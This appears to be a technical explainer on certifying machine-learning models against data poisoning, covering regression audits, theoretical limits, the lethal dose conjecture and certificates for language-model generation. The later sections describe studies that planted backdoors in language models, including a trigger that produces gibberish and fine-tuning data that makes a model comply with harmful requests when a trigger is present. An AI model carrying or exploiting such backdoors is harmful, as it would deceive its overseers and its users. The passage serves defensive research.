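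Freund and Hopkins write the problem as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per training point. On nearly all the Boston regressions with two features, a commercial solver brought the upper and lower bounds within 1% of each other. They also solved seven microcredit studies exactly. With a single yes-or-no feature, such as access to a loan, the coefficient is the difference between two group averages. Reducing a positive difference means removing the highest outcomes from the group with the higher average and the lowest from the other, so the search only has to sort both groups and try every way of dividing the removals between them.

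With more features, the solver often proved nothing. Even on an artificial dataset with 1,000 points, four features and a clear trend, it gave no useful lower bound. A separate method based on eigenvalues proved that at least 10% of those points would have to be removed, but that method didn't help on real data.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, overcome this limit by proving how wrong the influence estimate can be. Their method, ACRE, first rescales the features so that XᵀX is the identity matrix. The true effect of removing k points is then the sum of their influence estimates plus a correction, and the correction is at most

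M₂M₃/(1 − M₁), as long as M₁ is below 1.

Each M is an upper bound on the length of a sum of k vectors, one per removed point. M₁ bounds how much the removals can change XᵀX, M₂ bounds the combined effect of the removed residuals, and M₃ bounds how much the change in XᵀX can affect the coefficient in question. Sorting the influence estimates gives the largest possible sum for k points, and adding the bound on the correction to that sum gives a certificate.

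Finding the longest sum exactly would be hard, but sorting gives an upper bound here too. The squared length of a sum of k vectors is the sum of all k² inner products between them. For each training point, ACRE adds up its k largest inner products, then adds up the k largest totals. No sum of k of the vectors can have a squared length above this result.

ACRE fails when removals could eliminate a whole category, such as every record from one country, because M₁ then reaches 1. A second method, OHARE, first adjusts the other features and the labels for category averages, then finds the worst way to spread the removals across the categories. The table compares its lower bounds with the smallest sets that search methods found for five economic results.

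| Result | Records | Features | Proven minimum | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy and reported growth | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 |
| Cash transfers, least stable result | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, most stable result | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 |
| Oregon health insurance, general health | 23,361 | 18 | 77 | 257 |
| Oregon health insurance, mental health | 21,601 | 18 | 31 | 118 |

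For one of the cash-transfer results, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the smallest flipping set has exactly five records. Across all 14 regressions tested, the smallest flipping set found was at most about four times the proven lower bound. Each audit took less than ten minutes on one processor core, but the larger ones needed over 30 GB of memory to store inner products between all pairs of records.

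Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the same calculation can audit a single prediction if the test input's features replace the vector that picks out one coefficient. This works directly for ACRE, but OHARE assumes that the question doesn't involve the categories themselves, so it doesn't directly cover a prediction that depends on, for example, the applicant's country. Extending the proofs to logistic regression, which both text-classification studies use, remains future work.

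## How certified budgets compare with theoretical limits and known attacks

A flipping set limits how large a certificate can be for one learner on one training set. Learning theory gives broader limits that apply to every learner. It assumes that the training points and the test input are drawn independently from the same distribution. An attacker sees all of them and alters some training points to try to make the prediction for the test input wrong. The theory bounds the error under attack, which is the share of test inputs for which the attacker can succeed.

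This error also limits how many predictions are unstable. If an attacker can cause errors on at most 1% of test inputs, every permitted dataset leads to the correct label on the rest, so at least 99% of predictions are stable.

### Budgets that shrink as a share of the data

A hypothesis class is a set of classifiers a learner can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. The class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner, given enough clean training points, almost certainly has error below any chosen level. The basic definition assumes that the task is realizable, meaning that some classifier in the class makes no errors.

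Gao and colleagues prove that any PAC learnable class remains learnable under attack if the budget b grows more slowly than the number of training points m. Their learner works much like Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), splitting the training data into about √(mb) parts. With a million training points and 100 replacements, there are 10,000 parts of 100 points each, and the attacker can reach at most 1% of them. If the budget is √m, adding data makes each part larger and reduces the share of parts the attacker can reach. The base models therefore become more accurate and the vote becomes harder to overturn. Counting the votes gives a certificate for each prediction.

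This learner is improper, meaning its classifier may lie outside the class. For example, a vote among linear classifiers is usually not linear. If the attacker must act before the learner draws its random numbers, a proper learner is enough. It trains one model on a random sample of √(m/b) points. In the example, the sample has 100 points and includes an altered one with probability at most 1%. But this method provides no certificates.

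A learner can do much worse if the attacker can alter a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues consider points on two parallel circles, with one label on the upper circle and the opposite label on the lower one. The learner must separate them with a flat boundary through the point midway between the circles' centres. To attack a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted boundary fits the altered labels perfectly, so the data look like clean data from a different task. Any learner that would solve that task must get the target wrong. The attacker can do this to any point, so with enough training data the error under attack approaches 100%, even if the attacker can flip only 0.1% of the labels.

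Gao and colleagues also attacked real models and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways to prevent overfitting, didn't help.

### The best possible error for a fixed share

A learner can do better against a fixed share of altered points if it gives up on reaching zero error. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that the best achievable error in a realizable task is proportional to

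d × η,

where η is the share of training points that the attacker can replace and d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of points for which the class contains a classifier for every possible labelling. With two features, a straight line can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but no set of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers with ten features, it is 11.

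The learner that achieves this rate is again a vote over disjoint parts, each with about 1/(7η) points. With a million training points and η = 0.1%, there are 7,000 parts of about 143 points. The attacker's 1,000 replacements can affect at most a seventh of the parts, so a flip also requires more than a third of the unaffected base models to be wrong. Each base model's average error is of order dη, so this can happen on only a similar share of test inputs. For most of the others, the learner can certify the prediction against about ηm replacements, or roughly 1,000 here.

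This is consistent with the two-circles example, which concerns learners whose error on clean data eventually falls to zero. With η = 0.1%, most of the 143-point parts contain nothing from the two short arcs, so the altered labels don't change the outcome of the vote. Genuine labels there wouldn't change it either, however much data the bank collected. A learner that withstands changes to 0.1% of its data can't learn a pattern that appears only in that 0.1%.

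No learner can improve on the rate dη by more than a constant factor. If d rare inputs each make up a share η of the data and their labels are unrelated, an attacker can replace nearly every copy of the targeted input, leaving the learner to guess its label. Hanneke and colleagues report a large gap between the constants in their upper and lower bounds, so the theory doesn't yet give an exact limit for a particular task.

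### Noisy labels and random learners

The agnostic setting doesn't assume that any classifier in the class is perfect. This suits loan data, because two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose the training set has 10,000 applicants with identical records, each with a 50% chance of repaying. The number who repaid will typically differ from 5,000 by only about 50, so changing 100 labels is usually enough to give either label the majority. If the learner predicts the majority label, an attacker who knows whether the next such applicant will repay can make nearly every prediction wrong, even though a coin toss would be right half the time.

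Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness. For some distribution, an attacker can force its error to about twice that of the best classifier in the class, or higher. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that a randomised learner can avoid it. The excess error, which is the error under attack minus that of the best classifier, can then be as low as order

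√(dη),

up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better.

The loan example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the bank draws a threshold at random between 40% and 60%, and predicts "repaid" if the share of applicants who repaid is above it. Changing 1% of the labels moves this share by one percentage point, so the share crosses the threshold with a probability of at most 5%. Without an attack, the random threshold adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the error. A wider range makes attacks less likely to succeed but adds more error without an attack. The best width makes both the probability of a successful attack and the added error proportional to √η.

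The attacker may know the threshold. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that seeing the learner's random numbers doesn't have to help an attacker, as long as the data distribution doesn't depend on them. Once the bank draws its threshold, it can also issue ordinary certificates. If 55% of applicants repaid and the threshold is 48%, changing 6% of the labels can't flip the prediction.

The table shows the two rates for linear classifiers with ten features. The true limits differ from these rates by unknown constant factors, so only the proportions are meaningful.

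| Share of points replaced | Realizable task, dη | Agnostic task, √(dη) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 11% | 33% |

More training data doesn't remove the excess error if the attacker still controls the same share of it. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

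### The lethal dose conjecture

The VC dimension describes a whole class of classifiers, while a certificate concerns one prediction. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit for each test input. Let m now be the smallest number of clean training points with which some learner predicts the input's most likely label with a fixed high probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that among N training points, no learner can tolerate more than the order of

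N/m

insertions and removals. Beyond that, an attacker can make it do no better than a random guess. The conjecture excludes learners that favour one label regardless of the data. With 50,000 training points, the limit is of order 50 if the task needs 1,000 clean points, and of order 500 if it needs 100.

Suppose, for example, that a learner must memorise unrelated labels for 1,000 equally common inputs. It needs on the order of 1,000 training points before it is likely to have seen the target input. In a training set of 50,000, the target appears about 50 times, so an attacker can erase all evidence about it by altering those 50 points.

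Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument, which considers two data distributions, U and V, that call for different labels on x and have total variation distance δ. An attacker can make N points from U look exactly like N points from V by altering δN of them on average. Telling U and V apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean points. If about 1/δ points are also enough, then the number needed, m, is about 1/δ, and the attack needs about N/m changes.

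The conjecture remains unproven in general, but Wang and colleagues prove it for memorisation and for a task where the learner only has to match clusters of inputs to class names. They make a similar argument for classes with bell-shaped distributions.

The general argument has a gap, because telling two distributions apart can take far more than 1/δ points when labels are noisy. Suppose 51% of a million identical applicants repaid. A learner needs about 4,100 clean records to identify the majority label with 90% probability, so N/m is about 240. But "repaid" leads by 20,000 in the full dataset, so the majority prediction stays the same after any 19,999 removals. If 50.1% repaid instead, N/m is about 2 and the lead is 2,000. The ratio of the lead to N/m keeps growing as the labels approach an even split, so the conjecture fails for such tasks whatever constant factor it allows.

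Where the conjecture holds, partitioning is close to optimal. If DPA's base models each train on m points and the winning label leads by a share g of the votes, the certified radius is about gN/(2m), which is within a constant factor of the limit. Larger certificates therefore have to come from base learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues reduced the data needed through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the base models then needed half as many images to reach the same accuracy, and the certified budgets roughly doubled. On a traffic-sign dataset, they needed a quarter to a third as many, and the budgets more than tripled.

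This also helps explain why nearest neighbours did much better than DPA in Jia and colleagues' tests. Their nearest-neighbour classifier measured distances between hand-designed image features, which make the task easier to learn from few examples. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA a similar classifier as its base learner, DPA's certificates became about as large as those for nearest neighbours.

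In the example with noisy labels, however, partitioning is far from optimal. Splitting the million records into parts of 4,100 gives about 244 votes and a certified radius of roughly 100, compared with 19,999 for one majority count over all the data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model sometimes had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble in their experiments.

All these limits concern an attacker who targets one test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may overestimate how much attacks can reduce overall accuracy, since different test inputs may require different poisoned points.

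### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Language models first learn to predict text from huge collections of documents, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by the share of the data that was poisoned, which suggested that attacks on larger models would need more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning at the time, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

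The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice as much data. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each combination was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

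The attack planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

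The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model trains further on a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results.

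Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and they didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that makes a model safe and helpful. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

### Backdoors and fixed test inputs

A backdoor attack can succeed without changing the model's response to any ordinary prompt. In the fine-tuning experiments, the models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, even if the prompt contained a phrase similar to it. Certifying the response to an ordinary prompt therefore doesn't rule out a working backdoor, and the defender can't certify the response to a prompt containing the trigger without knowing the trigger.

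This difference also explains how 250 documents can be enough at every size, although the lethal dose conjecture gives a limit that grows with N when m is fixed. Clean documents contain no examples of the trigger, so more of them provide little evidence about what should follow it. Ordinary pretraining is also not designed to resist poisoning, so it may tolerate far fewer poisoned documents than the best possible learner would. Souly and colleagues suggest that 250 may also be enough because larger models can learn from fewer examples.

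Certified budgets can look larger than they are when papers give them as percentages. A certificate against changes to 0.5% of a 1,000-example fine-tuning set covers only five examples. The same percentage of a pretraining collection would cover far more than 250 documents, but nobody can obtain such a certificate just by scaling up current methods. With DPA, certifying a response against 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 base models, even if they all vote the same way. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 base models would give each one 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

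### Certificates for language models

Interval methods have so far certified only small networks that use the outputs of a fixed language model. Voting can handle larger models, but text generation raises two problems that classification doesn't. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a change to one token can alter everything that follows. The same answer can also be worded in many acceptable ways, so a proof that the wording can't change may be stricter than necessary.

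Ghitu and Wicker (2026) address both problems in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They apply DPA to the data used after pretraining and let the models vote on every token. They then certify stability, which means that no token changes, and validity, which means that the attacker can't make the ensemble produce a particular harmful token or phrase, even if other changes are possible.

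For stability, DPA's formula applies to the first token. If no training-data change within the budget can alter that token, the second vote always starts from the same text, so the formula applies again, and the same reasoning covers each later token. The certificate for a whole passage is therefore the smallest of its tokens' certificates.

Certifying validity requires a different count, which Ghitu and Wicker call Targeted Partition Aggregation. Suppose 100 models cast 45 votes for token A, 40 for B, 15 for C and none for a harmful token H. Three changed votes can make B overtake A, so A is stable under only two changes. To make H win, the attacker must move votes from both A and B to H until H has more than either. After 28 changes, A and B still have 57 votes between them, so at least one has 29 or more and H loses. After 29 changes, A and B can be down to 28 each, and H wins. So the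 ensemble is valid with respect to H under up to 28 changes.

Ghitu and Wicker certified that an AI agent's tool calls, the commands it sends to other software, stayed valid when attackers could modify up to 0.5% of the dataset. In other tests, they certified over 90% of outputs as valid against nine changes for stretches of more than 20 tokens. They could certify stability for stretches of eight tokens when the models trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. Certificates were substantially stronger when models trained on example answers instead.

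Ghitu and Wicker describe their certificates as the first certified guarantees for language generation. The earlier certificates they review cover related problems, such as trigger words in text classification, classification from a few examples, or corrupted documents that a model looks up when it answers. None of these covers the pretraining of a language model. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates protect the data used after pretraining but not the pretraining data, so they hold only if the original model has not been poisoned. They therefore do not cover the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments.

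For fine-tuning, the certified budgets vary widely. In an illustration by Ghitu and Wicker, no attacker who changes fewer than 250 training inputs can alter the first few tokens of an agent's reply, and they say their methods can give stronger guarantees. However, their test with nine changes covers far fewer than the 100 poisoned examples that were enough to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative in an earlier attack cited by Souly and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, and voting among an ensemble of models may protect against more changes than it can certify. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests of practical backdoor attacks, voting reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is slow generation, because every model in the ensemble has to run for each token. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes generation much faster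 but weakens the certificates.
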